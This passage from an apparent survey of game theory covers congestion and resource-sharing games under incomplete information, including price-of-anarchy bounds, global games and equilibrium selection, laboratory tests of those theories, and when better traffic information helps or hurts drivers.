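If all agents have the same chance *p* of being present, the game is equivalent to one with full information and different costs. Suppose each user's cost on a road equals the number of users. If *x* − 1 others also plan to use the road, a present agent expects a cost of 1 + (*x* − 1)*p*, so each additional agent planning to use it raises the expected cost by *p* instead of 1.

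When costs rise linearly with the load, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if *p* is at most 1/4. When *p* is above about 0.38, the bound is 1 + *p* + *p*²/(1 + *p*), which equals 5/3 at *p* = 1/2 and approaches the full-information bound of 5/2 as *p* approaches 1. The game with three agents and six resources, in which everyone could get stuck with the longer set, reaches this second bound if the costs of the *h* resources are multiplied by *p*. At *p* = 1/2, a present agent expects a cost of 1.5 if all three plan to use their shorter sets and 2.5 if all three plan to use their longer ones, yet the worse pattern is still stable. Cominetti and colleagues compare each equilibrium with the best plan a central planner could fix before learning who will turn up, so the planner has no better information than the agents.

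A lower *p* also means less traffic, so these figures do not show that uncertainty itself lowers the ratio. If the expected number of agents stays the same, uncertainty can raise or lower it. Three agents who are certain to be present can produce a ratio of 5/2, while six agents who are each present half the time can produce at most 5/3. But on two roads, one whose travel time equals its load and one whose travel time is always 5/2, two agents who are certain to be present produce a ratio of 8/7, while four who are each present half the time produce a ratio of at least 5/4.

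### Users who do not know each other's traffic

Agents may also know that others are present but not how much of a resource they will use. In *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006) studied users who each send their traffic over one of several parallel links. The delay on a link is its total traffic divided by its capacity. They proved that an equilibrium in which no user randomises always exists, even if the users' amounts of traffic are correlated. The proof also covers users who need several resources at once, provided that the delay on every resource is a linear function of its traffic.

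Because delays are linear, the expected delay on a resource depends only on its expected traffic. Linearity also means that users who share a resource harm each other equally, once each user's delay is weighted by its own traffic and by the probability that both types occur. In their proof, Gairing and colleagues used these weighted delays to build a potential function that falls whenever any type of any user switches to a resource with a lower expected delay. The plan with the lowest potential is therefore an equilibrium.

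Sometimes a plan is stable only if a user's choice of link depends on how much traffic it has. Suppose a slow link has capacity 1, a fast link has capacity 5, and the delay on each is its total traffic divided by its capacity. One user always has 10 units of traffic, and another has either 1 or 5 units with equal probability. The large user takes the fast link, where its expected delay is at most 2.6, compared with at least 10 on the slow one. If the other user has 1 unit, it takes the slow link, where its delay is 1 instead of 2.2. If it has 5 units, it takes the fast link, where its delay is 3 instead of 5.

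Correlated types can have the same effect even when the links are identical. Suppose there are three users and two equally likely situations. In one, user 1 has 1 unit of traffic and user 2 has 2 units, and in the other, the amounts are swapped. User 3 always has 1 unit, but it learns from its type which situation has occurred. If users 1 and 2 each kept to one link in both situations, they would have to use different links, and user 3 would want to join whichever of them had less traffic. User 3 would therefore have to switch links when its type changes, although its traffic stays the same.

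If the links are identical and the types independent, users can ignore their types. A user's own traffic adds the same delay on every link, and its type reveals nothing about the other users, so the same link is best for all its types. To find an equilibrium, one can treat each user as if it always had its average traffic and place the users one by one, from largest to smallest, on the link with the least traffic so far.

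Gairing and colleagues also showed that, for *n* users on *m* identical links, the worst equilibrium is the one where every user picks every link with equal probability. Each user's expected delay is then its own traffic plus 1/*m* of everyone else's. These delays add up to (*m* + *n* − 1)/*m* times the expected total traffic. No plan can bring the sum below the expected total traffic, because each user at least delays itself. The total delay in the worst equilibrium is therefore at most (*m* + *n* − 1)/*m* times that of the best plan, or 3.5 times for six users on two links.

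This bound is the same whether or not users know each other's traffic, and the ratio can come close to it even when they do. If one of six users has far more traffic than the other five, that user should have a link to itself, but when everyone picks at random, each of the other five picks the heavy user's link half the time.

Private information does matter when the measure is the expected delay of the worst-off user. With known traffic, the ratio is at most 2 − 1/*m*, or 1.5 for two links, but with private types it can come close to 3.5 for six users on two links. In the bad cases, users usually have a small job and very rarely an enormous one. A good plan reserves one link for the enormous jobs, which rarely occur at the same time. If everyone picks a link at random instead, each small job has a slight chance of sharing a link with an enormous one, which greatly raises its expected delay.

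### Carrying guarantees over to private types

The proof of the full-information bound of 5/2 uses the cost each agent would face if it alone switched to its part in the best pattern. These costs add up to at most 5/3 of the best total cost plus 1/3 of the current total. Game theorists call a game *smooth* if such an inequality holds for every pair of patterns, whether or not either is an equilibrium.

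With private types, agents cannot carry out this comparison directly. An agent's part in the best pattern depends on everyone's type, and it knows only its own. Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, and Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, independently found a way round this:

1. An agent invents types for all the others by drawing them at random from the known probabilities. It works out the best pattern for its own real type together with the invented ones, and considers taking its part in that pattern.
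2. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, this does not lower its expected cost.
3. If types are independent, the agent's real type together with the invented ones is statistically just like a real set of types, and it has no connection with what the other agents are actually doing. On average, the comparison is therefore between two unrelated populations, one in equilibrium and one in the best pattern for its own types.
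4. The smoothness inequality applies to these two populations. The expected equilibrium cost is at most 5/3 of the expected best cost plus 1/3 of itself, which again gives 5/2.

The last step requires the inequality to hold even if the two populations have different types. This is somewhat stronger than requiring it separately for each set of types, but congestion games meet the condition because the inequality involves only the loads on each resource. Syrgkanis proved this for users whose amounts of traffic are private. When costs rise linearly, the bound is 2.5 if all users have equal traffic and about 2.618 if their traffic differs.

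The third step requires independent types. If types are correlated, an agent's own type is a clue to what the others are doing, as it was for user 3 above, and an invented population can no longer replace a real one. Roughgarden pointed out that no general theorem of this kind holds for correlated types, and gave an example from auctions. When bidders with independent valuations bid separately for several goods under certain rules, they achieve at least half the best possible total value, but the guaranteed share shrinks as the number of goods grows if their valuations are correlated.

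Correlation is not always so harmful. José Correa and co-authors proved in 2019 that the 5/2 bound still holds when agents' presence is correlated in any way, for instance because bad weather keeps many drivers at home. If the benchmark is a plan fixed in advance, an agent's part in it does not depend on who else turns up, so the agent can follow it without inventing types for the others.

Syrgkanis concluded that better information does not necessarily improve the efficiency guarantee in these games. The guarantee is set by the worst game in a large class, so information can still matter in a particular game, as it does for the two agents who would get 1.8 instead of 1.7 if they knew whether they had a rival. Syrgkanis's benchmark also differs from that of Cominetti and colleagues, because its best pattern uses everyone's types, which no agent knows.

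When *n* users split fixed costs and have full information, at least one equilibrium has a total cost of at most about log *n* times the minimum. Syrgkanis (2015), in *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information*, showed that in several such games, including ones where users jointly pay for network links, bounds of this order also hold when users' types are private.

### Agents without probabilities

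All these agents know how likely each situation is. But a user of a shared server may know how many accounts exist and have no idea how many are active. For such cases, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, proposed a form of stability called a *safety-level equilibrium*. Each agent takes the others' plans as given and chooses whatever gives it the best result in the worst situation its information allows. Hyafil and Boutilier had suggested that agents should instead minimise their greatest possible regret.

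On competitive resources, the worst case is that every possible agent is present. Agents who plan for the worst case and know only that there are at most *n* of them therefore behave exactly as if they knew there were *n*. If every additional user lowers a resource's payoff, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all agents choose among the resources with the same probabilities.

In the example with two possible agents, each one now acts as if its rival were certain to be there and picks A with probability 3/4. When both are present, they average 1.5 each, the same as if they knew of each other. A lone agent averages 2.75 instead of 3. If each agent is present 80% of the time, a present agent averages 1.75. This is less than the 1.8 it would average if agents knew whether they had a rival, but more than the 1.7 it would average if they knew only the probability and acted on it. Agents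 who assume the worst do better here because they crowd onto A less often. If rivals are present less than a third of the time, agents do worse by assuming the worst than by acting on the probability.

Agents can even do better when they don't know how many others are present. Suppose two agents are present but think a third might be, and each additional user of A or B again lowers its payoff by 2. The two agents now act as if there were three. They pick A with probability 5/8 instead of 3/4, and each expects 1.5625 instead of 1.5.

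Agents that don't know how many others are present can do better for the same reason that a toll helps Pigou's drivers, who otherwise ignore the delay they cause. When payoffs fall linearly with crowding, an agent lowers the others' total payoff by as much as they lower its own. If *k* agents are present and each imagines twice as many rivals as it has, 2(*k* − 1) instead of *k* − 1, it acts as if it were counting both losses. Including itself, it then believes that 2*k* − 1 agents are present. In *Two-terminal routing games with unknown active players*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) proved that ignorance helps most when agents believe exactly this number are present, which is three when there are actually two.

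They also proved that, with linear costs and enough agents present, agents who each pick one of several parallel resources never do worse for not knowing how many of them there are, however large they think the number might be. Agents who can split their traffic between resources sometimes do worse. In one example, two agents each send one unit over two links. The cost per unit equals the load on the first link and the load plus 1 on the second. Each agent's cost is 1.444 if they know there are two of them and 1.438 if they think there might be three. Not knowing makes no difference if they think there might be five, and it makes them worse off if they think there might be more. An agent that splits its traffic already takes into account how its own units delay each other, so its split starts closer to the best one, and allowing for more agents soon moves it past that point.

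Whether ignorance helps therefore depends on which way it distorts the agents' estimate of the crowd. In the example with *p* = 0.8, an agent whose rival is present acts as if it had only 0.8 of a rival, which makes A look better than it is. In the examples where Ashlagi and colleagues find a benefit, agents assume more rivals than there are, which offsets their disregard for the crowding they cause one another. A lone agent crowds nobody else, so caution can only hurt it. The benefits Ashlagi and colleagues find are also small, about 4% for agents who pick one resource and half a percent for those who split their traffic. They acknowledge that always planning for the worst may be too conservative, and suggest studying agents who know the probabilities as well.

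### Unequal information about rewards

Agents may also differ in what they know about the resources. *A Two-Player Resource-Sharing Game with Asymmetric Information* (Wijewardena and Neely, 2023) studies two agents who each choose one of several resources with random rewards. If both choose the same resource, they split its reward equally. Both know how the rewards are distributed, but before choosing, each may also see the actual rewards of some resources that the other cannot see. For example, a firm might know the true revenue of one market and only the average revenue of another, while its competitor knows the reverse.

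An agent that cannot see a resource's reward cannot time its visits, and it also faces more crowding when the reward is high, because rivals who can see the reward come then. Suppose a resource yields 0 or 10 with equal probability, and an informed rival uses it only when it yields 10. An uninformed agent that always uses the resource gets nothing on bad days and splits the reward on good days, for an average of 2.5. If the rival used the resource equally often but without knowing the reward, the agent would average 3.75. An agent that judges the resource only by its average reward and how often the rival uses it will therefore overestimate its value.

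The game still has a potential function, so if the two agents take turns choosing their best response, they reach a pattern in which neither can gain more than a small amount by switching. This takes at most twice the sum of the resources' average rewards, divided by that small amount, in turns. But this pattern is not always the best available. In Wijewardena and Neely's simulation with three resources whose average rewards were 2, 1 and 1, the procedure ended at a pattern where one agent could have done better without making the other worse off.

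Wijewardena and Neely also considered an agent that wants the highest expected reward it can guarantee, whatever its rival does. This is more pessimistic than a safety-level equilibrium, in which agents fear that more rivals may be present but still expect them to follow their plans. If neither agent can see any rewards, the cautious agent should choose only among some of the resources with the highest averages, and pick the better ones among these less often. With averages of 3 and 2, it should pick the better resource 40% of the time and the worse one 60%. A rival can then do equal damage on either resource, and the agent is guaranteed 1.8 on average. Always picking the better resource would guarantee only 1.5.

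For the same reason, an agent may choose a resource less often when its average reward rises. In a simulation with three resources, two of which had an average reward of 1, the cautious agent chose the third less and less often as its average reward rose from 0.8 to 1.9. Such caution can lower an agent's reward when the rival is not hostile. With two resources of equal average reward, an agent can guarantee itself only three-quarters of that average, whereas two agents who settle on different resources each get all of it.

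## How do private signals decide where agents gather when sharing pays?

When payoffs rise with the load, agents who know the payoffs exactly may all gather at A or all gather at B, as in the six-agent example. The payoffs alone do not determine which resource they choose.

But agents seldom know payoffs exactly, and a little doubt can remove all but one equilibrium. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied what they called global games, in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each agent observes the result with some private noise. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to large populations in a 1998 model of currency attacks and set out the general theory in *Global Games* (2000).

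### Joining or staying out

Suppose a very large number of agents each decide whether to join a resource or stay out. An agent who stays out gets 0. An agent who joins gets θ, the quality of the resource, minus the share of agents who stay out. If everyone joins, each gets θ, while an agent who joins alone gets θ − 1.

If all the agents know θ and it is above 1, everyone joins, because even a lone user gains from joining. If θ is below 0, everyone stays out, because an agent loses by joining even when all the others join. Between 0 and 1, there are two stable patterns in which nobody randomises: everyone joins or everyone stays out.

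Now suppose each agent sees only a private signal, which equals θ plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The agents also have a *flat prior*, meaning they regard every value of θ as equally likely before seeing their signals. An agent's best estimate of θ is then its signal. A *threshold strategy* is a plan to join if the signal is above a certain value and stay out if it is below.

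Suppose all the others use the threshold *k*. For an agent whose signal is exactly *k*, the others who join are those with higher signals, so the share who join depends on the agent's rank. That rank depends only on the errors in the signals, and the agent cannot infer from its signal whether its own error is high or low. It is therefore equally likely to have any rank. This makes every share of joiners from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the agent expects half the others to stay out on average, and its expected payoff from joining is *k* − 1/2. At the threshold, joining and staying out must be equally good, so *k* = 1/2.

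The size of the noise doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how well the agents coordinate. If θ is 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84% of the agents get signals above 1/2 and join. If the standard deviation is 0.01, practically all of them do.

Morris and Shin pointed out that agents can reach the same decision without subtle reasoning. An agent can estimate θ from its signal, assume that every share of joiners is equally likely, and choose the best action under that assumption. The assumption is wrong for an agent far from the threshold, because most of the others will make the same choice as it does, but the agent still chooses correctly.

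### Why only one equilibrium survives

So far, the argument shows only that a threshold of 1/2 is an equilibrium. To show that there is no other, one can repeatedly rule out choices that no agent would make. With errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, this works as follows:

1. An agent with a signal below 0 stays out whatever the others do, because it expects a loss even if they all join.
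2. An agent with a signal just above 0 can work this out. It expects nearly half the others to have signals below 0 and stay out, so joining would cost it almost 1/2. Even if everyone with a signal above 0 joined, an agent would need a signal of at least 0.148 for joining to pay.
3. Agents with signals below 0.148 therefore stay out as well, which makes joining less attractive for those just above them. Further rounds raise the limit to 0.245, 0.314 and 0.363, and it keeps approaching 1/2.
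4. The same reasoning works from the other end. Agents with signals above 1 join whatever the others do, which leads those above 0.852 to join, then those above 0.755 and 0.686, and so on down towards 1/2.

The two limits meet at 1/2, so only the threshold strategy is left. With less noise, each round rules out less, but the limits still meet at 1/2.

Even a tiny error in private signals can keep agents from joining together. An agent with a signal of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.01 is practically certain that everyone could gain by joining, and that the others know it too. But it also thinks that some of the others have slightly lower signals, that those agents think others have lower signals still, and so on. This chain eventually reaches agents who would stay out whatever the others did. If everyone can see that θ is 0.4 and knows that the others see it too, there is no such chain, and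 joining together is stable.

The argument requires that θ might be so low or so high that agents would ignore one another, and that joining becomes more attractive as others join. On a competitive resource, an agent who expects the others to stay out has more reason to join, so ruling out a choice for agents with extreme signals does not push agents with nearby signals in the same direction. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) shows that threshold equilibria also exist when each agent's signal is a count of random events instead of a draw from a bell curve.

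### Two cooperative resources

We can use the same method to find where the six agents gather. Suppose A now gives each user θ plus its load, so θ is A's value apart from the benefit of sharing it, and B still gives each user 1.5 times its load. If the agents know θ, gathering at A is stable when θ is at least −4.5, and gathering at B is stable when θ is at most 8. Both are stable across the wide range from −4.5 to 8, so the agents could gather at either resource.

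When each agent has a private signal of θ, an agent at the threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the six, so it considers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others on A equally likely. Whichever resource it chooses, it expects an average load of 3.5, including itself. Its average payoff is θ + 3.5 from A and 5.25 from B, and these are equal at the threshold, θ = 1.75. In the original example, where θ is 0, agents who are slightly uncertain about θ would therefore gather at B, which is also the better outcome.

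The threshold is closely related to Rosenthal's potential. When everyone is on one resource, the potential is the sum of the six payoffs that an agent at the threshold averages for that resource. It is 21 + 6θ with everyone on A and 31.5 with everyone on B. These are equal at the threshold, where θ is 1.75, so in this game the agents gather on whichever resource gives the higher potential when everyone uses it.

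Morris and Shin give the general rule for two options and a very large population. The threshold is the value of θ at which the advantage of one option over the other, averaged over all possible shares of users, is zero. The rule holds even if the agents' prior is not flat, as long as the prior stays fixed while their private errors become small.

Agents with precise private signals can gather at the worse resource. If θ is 2.5, all six gather at A and get 8.5 each, although they would get 9 each at B. Gathering at B is better for everyone when θ is below 3, but the agents choose A once θ exceeds 1.75. The thresholds differ because B's bonus for company is 3 higher than A's at full load. An agent unsure about the others instead compares the bonuses at the average load of 3.5, where B's is only 1.75 higher. Similarly, in the joining game, everyone would gain from joining together whenever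 θ is positive, but agents join only when θ exceeds 1/2.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already distinguished *payoff-dominant* equilibria, which give every agent more than the alternative does, from *risk-dominant* ones, which are safer when agents are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two agents and two options, an option is risk-dominant if it is better for an agent who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Joining, for example, is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in any game with two agents and two options, agents must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise disappears. With more agents, Harsanyi and Selten's formal definition can give a slightly different threshold from the average over all shares.

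Agents may be able to avoid the worse outcome by talking first. Morris and Shin describe two agents who announce their signals before deciding whether to join. If an agent that stays out gains nothing when the other joins, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and join whenever that is best for them together. If each agent gains a little from the other's joining, whether or not it joins too, each has a reason to exaggerate, and they can no longer rely on honest announcements to reach the best outcome.

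The order of moves can also matter. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) gives conditions under which two players who prepare their actions in advance reach the payoff-dominant outcome. This result requires both players' consent. If one player can override the other's veto with little loss of payoff, the safe outcome may remain possible.

With more than two resources, the prediction is less definite. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single strategy for each agent still survives as the noise in the signals disappears, for any number of agents and actions. But which strategy survives may depend on how the noise is distributed. Someone who knew the payoffs of three technical standards might therefore be unable to predict which one firms would choose.

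### News that everyone sees

With a flat prior, all information about θ is private. Agents often share some of it, such as a published forecast. Suppose everyone in the joining game sees a forecast *y* whose error has a standard deviation of τ, while the private errors have a standard deviation of σ. Each agent now combines the two into one estimate. Morris and Shin proved that there is a single equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if and only if

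(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

The equilibrium is therefore unique only if private information is precise enough relative to public information. When private errors are small, their size σ can be at most about 3.5τ², where τ is the size of the public forecast's error. If τ halves, the limit on σ falls to about a quarter of its previous value.

If private signals have an error of 0.1 and the forecast has an error of 0.2, the left side of the condition is about 3.5. This is below 2π (about 6.3), so there is only one equilibrium. If the forecast's error is also 0.1, the left side is about 67, and there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, with a forecast of 0.5, agents join in one equilibrium if their estimate is above roughly 0, and in another only if it is above roughly 1.

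Precise public information undermines the earlier argument because an agent no longer thinks its signal is equally likely to have any rank among the agents' signals. If its own estimate is well below a reliable public forecast, it concludes that its private signal was unusually low and that most of the others have higher ones. It may then join because it expects the others to join, and they may join for the same reason. If it expects them all to join only when their estimates are very high, it will do the same.

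Even when there is only one equilibrium, shared news has a strong effect. In the example with a forecast error of 0.2, when the forecast is 0.5, agents join if their estimate is above 0.5, but a forecast of 0.6 lowers this cutoff to about 0.27. The higher forecast raises each agent's estimate, and it also lowers the cutoff because it gives each agent a reason to expect more others to join.

Where several equilibria remain, agents can coordinate on a public signal unrelated to the payoffs, which economists call a *sunspot*. *Sunspots in Global Games* notes that this cannot happen in equilibrium when private signals leave only one equilibrium.

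In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013), agents start with different beliefs about the payoffs instead of a shared forecast, and they know that they disagree. If their beliefs differ enough, there is again only one equilibrium, because the agents no longer have a common starting belief to coordinate on.

### Prices and visible moves

The condition on precision assumes that public and private information come from separate sources, but in a market, public information often comes from what privately informed people do. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning examined this in a game where joining costs *c* and pays 1 if the share of agents who join exceeds a hurdle θ. Currency attacks and bank runs both work this way. A currency attack, for example, succeeds only if enough speculators sell.

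If agents have only very precise private signals of the hurdle θ, an agent at the threshold considers every share of joiners equally likely, so the chance of clearing the hurdle is 1 − θ. Joining is worthwhile if this chance is at least the cost *c*. With a cost of 0.4, the agents succeed when the hurdle is below 0.6 and fail when it is above. If they also see a public signal, there is a single equilibrium as long as the standard deviation of the private errors is at most about 2.5 times the public signal's variance.

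Angeletos and Werning then let the agents trade an asset whose return depends on θ before they decide whether to join. Agents with better private information trade on it more heavily, so everyone can learn more from the price. In their model, the error in the price is proportional to the square of the private error. If the private error halves, the price's error falls to a quarter and its square to a sixteenth. The private error therefore grows relative to the square of the price's error, and several equilibria return once private information is precise enough. Better private signals have the opposite effect when the public forecast comes from outside.

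Several equilibria can also return if agents see a noisy public measure of how many others are joining. Its error shrinks in proportion to the private error, which is slower but still fast enough to have this effect. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) found that private information about others' actions does the same if it is precise enough.

These results depend on how much agents can learn from the price or the measure. Angeletos and Werning also considered an asset whose return is only loosely related to the hurdle, which makes the price a noisier signal of it. If this extra noise remains as private signals become very precise, it limits the price's precision, and there is again a single equilibrium.

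A failed attempt is public information too. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) let agents try repeatedly to clear the same hurdle. The first round has a single equilibrium. If the attempt fails, everyone knows that the hurdle is not very low, so there are no longer any agents who would join whatever the others did. Such agents were one of the two starting points for ruling out choices, and without them, never trying again is always an equilibrium.

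After an attempt fails, further attempts may also occur in equilibrium. As new private signals arrive, agents give less weight to the earlier failure, and some may come to think that the hurdle is within reach. If the agents initially expected a high hurdle, there can be any number of equilibria, with different numbers of attempts at different times. After a large attempt fails, there may be a period in which no new attempt is possible, followed by a period in which one could succeed but need not occur, even though the hurdle has not changed. Small, unseen changes in the hurdle have little effect on these results, but larger ones can alter them, because an agent may then get a signal so favourable that it would join whatever the others did.

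There can still be a single equilibrium when agents choose when to act. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026), agents can take a risky action immediately or wait for a second stage. With very many agents, there is a single signal threshold for acting early. If the noise in the signals is not too large, agents who value later payoffs more need a more favourable signal to act early.

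### Tests in the laboratory

People may not behave this way, because few would reason through many rounds of what others think. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups who knew the payoffs with groups who had private signals. Their earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail. It involved 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people each.

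Participants chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid *Y* if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew *Y* at random between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people were needed. This requirement had two versions. At *Y* = 50, for example, five people were needed in one and eight in the other. In 13 of the sessions everyone saw *Y*, and in the other 12 each person saw a private number within 10 of it. Each participant made 160 decisions, ten in each of 16 rounds, and learned the results after every round.

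Among inexperienced participants, about 92% of the sets of ten choices fitted a sensible threshold strategy, and this share did not differ significantly between public and private information. The table compares the average thresholds in the last four rounds of each half with two predictions. The payoff-dominant prediction is that participants take the risk whenever *Y* exceeds the safe payoff.

| Safe payoff | People needed at *Y* = 50 | Payoff-dominant threshold | Global-game threshold with private signals | Observed, *Y* public | Observed, signals private |
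|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 26.3 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.2 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 |

With private signals, the global-game prediction was close to what people did when the safe payoff was 20, but people took the risk much more readily than predicted when it was 50. In the sessions with public information, the thresholds lay between those predicted by payoff dominance and by the global-game solution. The rows with the lower hurdle come from only two sessions for each kind of information, so they are less reliable than the others.

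Heinemann and colleagues found that people became more cautious when the safe option paid more or when success needed more people, largely as the theory predicts. Payoff dominance ignores the number of people needed, so it cannot explain why people responded to it. The most cautious strategy, which is to take the risk only when one person is enough for success, cannot explain why they responded to the safe option's payoff.

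Play in the public sessions was orderly even though several equilibria were possible. In 24 of the 26 halves of these sessions, a clear dividing line separated the values of *Y* at which the risky option succeeded from those at which it failed. This line varied across sessions about as much with public information as with private signals. People were slightly bolder with public information, and the risky option began to succeed at a value of *Y* about 2.5 lower than with private signals.

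A simpler account fits the public sessions better than any of the standard equilibrium theories. It assumes that each person thinks every other person will take the risk with a probability of two-thirds. The resulting thresholds are within 2 of the observed ones in 14 of 22 cases, compared with 8 for payoff dominance. But Heinemann and colleagues chose two-thirds after seeing the data, so the account describes these results and still needs to be tested in other experiments.

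An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter had supported the theory more strongly. Participants approached the global-game solution whether their information was public or private. But that solution was also the most cautious strategy in the game, so caution alone could have led them to it. The unknown payoff also had only five possible values, which may have hidden small differences between the two conditions.

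A later test raises more doubt about the theory's central step. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky action after seeing private signals whose errors had a standard deviation of 0, 1, 10 or 20. In theory, more precise signals should make a person near the threshold less sure of what the other will do, until both choices seem equally likely. This uncertainty leads to the risk-dominant outcome. Most participants used thresholds, but as signals became more precise, their behaviour approached the efficient outcome instead.

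Szkup and Trevino also asked participants what they expected. Participants estimated the payoff fairly accurately, especially when signals were at least moderately precise. But they were too optimistic about the other person's willingness to take the risk when signals were precise, and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. They seem to have treated certainty about the payoff as certainty about each other. Agents like these would gather at the better resource more often when they have precise private signals, even though the theory gives them no reason to trust one another more.

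People may also misuse their signals. In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025), participants chose how precise their information would be, both in a game with others and in a similar task alone. They acquired too much information in both settings, but relied too heavily on their private information only in the game, where the outcome also depended on someone else.

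## Does better information lead to better outcomes?

A person who decides alone cannot lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. David Blackwell proved a general version of this in 1953. But when agents share resources, new information also changes what the others do, and their reaction can cancel the benefit or turn it into a loss.

### When crowding uses up the news

Suppose a very large number of drivers choose between two roads. The safe road always costs 1. The risky road's cost equals the share of drivers using it, plus 1 on bad days. Good and bad days are equally likely.

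If nobody knows whether the day is good or bad, the average travel time on the risky road is its share of traffic plus 1/2. Half the drivers take it, and everyone's expected travel time is 1. If everybody knows, all the drivers take the risky road on good days, which raises its travel time to 1, and the safe road on bad days, when their travel time is also 1. The information saves no time because on good days drivers keep joining the risky road until it is no faster than the safe one.

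A planner who knew the state could do better. On good days the planner would send half the drivers to each road, for an average cost of 0.75, and on bad days would send everyone to the safe road. The overall average would be 0.875. A planner who didn't know the state would always send a quarter of the drivers to the risky road, for an average of 0.9375. Knowing the state therefore lowers the average cost by 0.0625 when a planner assigns the roads, but doesn't lower it when drivers choose for themselves.

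In other cases, information makes every driver worse off. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two roads, where the travel time on each is the square of its share of traffic. One road, with either equally likely, has an added delay of 1. If drivers know which road has the delay, they all take the other one, and their travel time is 1. If they don't know, they split evenly, and their average travel time is 0.75. If travel time equaled the share of traffic instead of its square, the average would be 1 in both cases.

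Griesbach and colleagues studied public announcements to drivers who all make the same trip, where each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic and only the fixed part of that time is uncertain. They proved that revealing everything is always the best announcement if the network is series-parallel, meaning that its roads are joined end to end or side by side, without cross-links. For every other network, they showed that there is a case in which revealing everything is not best. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) reports the same division between networks when drivers are unsure how much traffic there will be.

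### Telling only some drivers

If only some drivers learn whether the day is good or bad, they take the risky road on good days and the safe road on bad ones. The others then adjust their choices until their average travel time is 1 on both roads.

| Share of drivers told | Average cost if told | Average cost if not told | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.8125 | 1 | 0.953 |
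| 50% | 0.875 | 1 | 0.9375 |
| 75% | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 100% | 1 | – | 1 |

Each newly informed driver crowds the road that other informed drivers use, so the advantage of being informed shrinks as more drivers become informed. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, proved a general version of this for drivers who subscribe to different traffic services. One group of subscribers has an advantage over another only if the first group is below a threshold size that depends on the network, the signals and the other groups. Its advantage never grows as drivers switch to it from the other group.

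In the main example, both roads have a fixed cost of 20. The first road has an added cost equal to its share of traffic, or three times that share after an accident, which happens on 20% of days. The second road's added cost is always twice its share. The first driver to learn about accidents saves about 0.19 on average compared with the others, but this advantage disappears once 27% of drivers are informed.

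Here the uninformed drivers benefit too. Each driver's cost is 20.82 if nobody is informed and 20.77 if at least 27% are. The benefit remains as more drivers become informed because both roads become congested and have the same fixed cost. When the two roads' total costs are equal, one more driver delays the others by the same amount on either road, so informed drivers split up as a planner would want. In the earlier example, the safe road never becomes congested, so drivers who choose the risky road cause delays they could have avoided by taking the safe one.

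Drivers with no information never have a shorter average travel time than an informed group, but drivers with better information can have a longer one than drivers with worse information. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one traffic information service is right 80% of the time and another 60%. If the better service has enough subscribers, their trips take longer on average than those of the other service's subscribers, because they all react to the same report and crowd one another. When drivers can choose their service, they switch until nobody can gain by switching, and average travel time is then the same for everyone.

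### Learning about a new road

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make every driver's trip longer. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows by example that drivers can also be worse off after learning about a road that already exists, as they might from a navigation app.

Drivers can take a direct road to their destination or go through a midpoint. Roads P and Q lead to the midpoint, and roads U and V lead from there to the destination. When a road carries x thousand drivers, its travel time is x for the direct road, x/2 for P, x + 0.75 for Q, 4x/3 for U, and always 2 for V. One group of 3,250 drivers knows only Q, U and the direct road, and another group of 1,000 knows only P, V and the direct road.

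1. In equilibrium, 750 drivers of the large group take Q and U, and 2,500 take the direct road. The small group takes P and V. Everyone pays 2.5.
2. The large group then learns about P, which is cheaper than Q. In the new equilibrium, 1,500 of its drivers take P and U, and 1,750 take the direct road.
3. The extra traffic makes P more expensive, and the small group moves to the direct road. Everyone now pays 2.75, including the drivers who learned about P.

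Drivers who learn about new roads cannot end up with higher travel costs if each driver picks one of several parallel roads. Suppose their costs did rise. Some roads must then have a higher travel cost than before, so each of these roads must carry more traffic. The drivers whose costs rose had used only these roads, because otherwise they could still travel at their old cost. Drivers whose costs did not rise cannot be using these roads now. All the traffic on these roads therefore comes from drivers who were already using one of them, so their total traffic cannot have grown, which contradicts the increase on each road. Drivers who learned nothing can still lose, because the newly informed ones may crowd their road.

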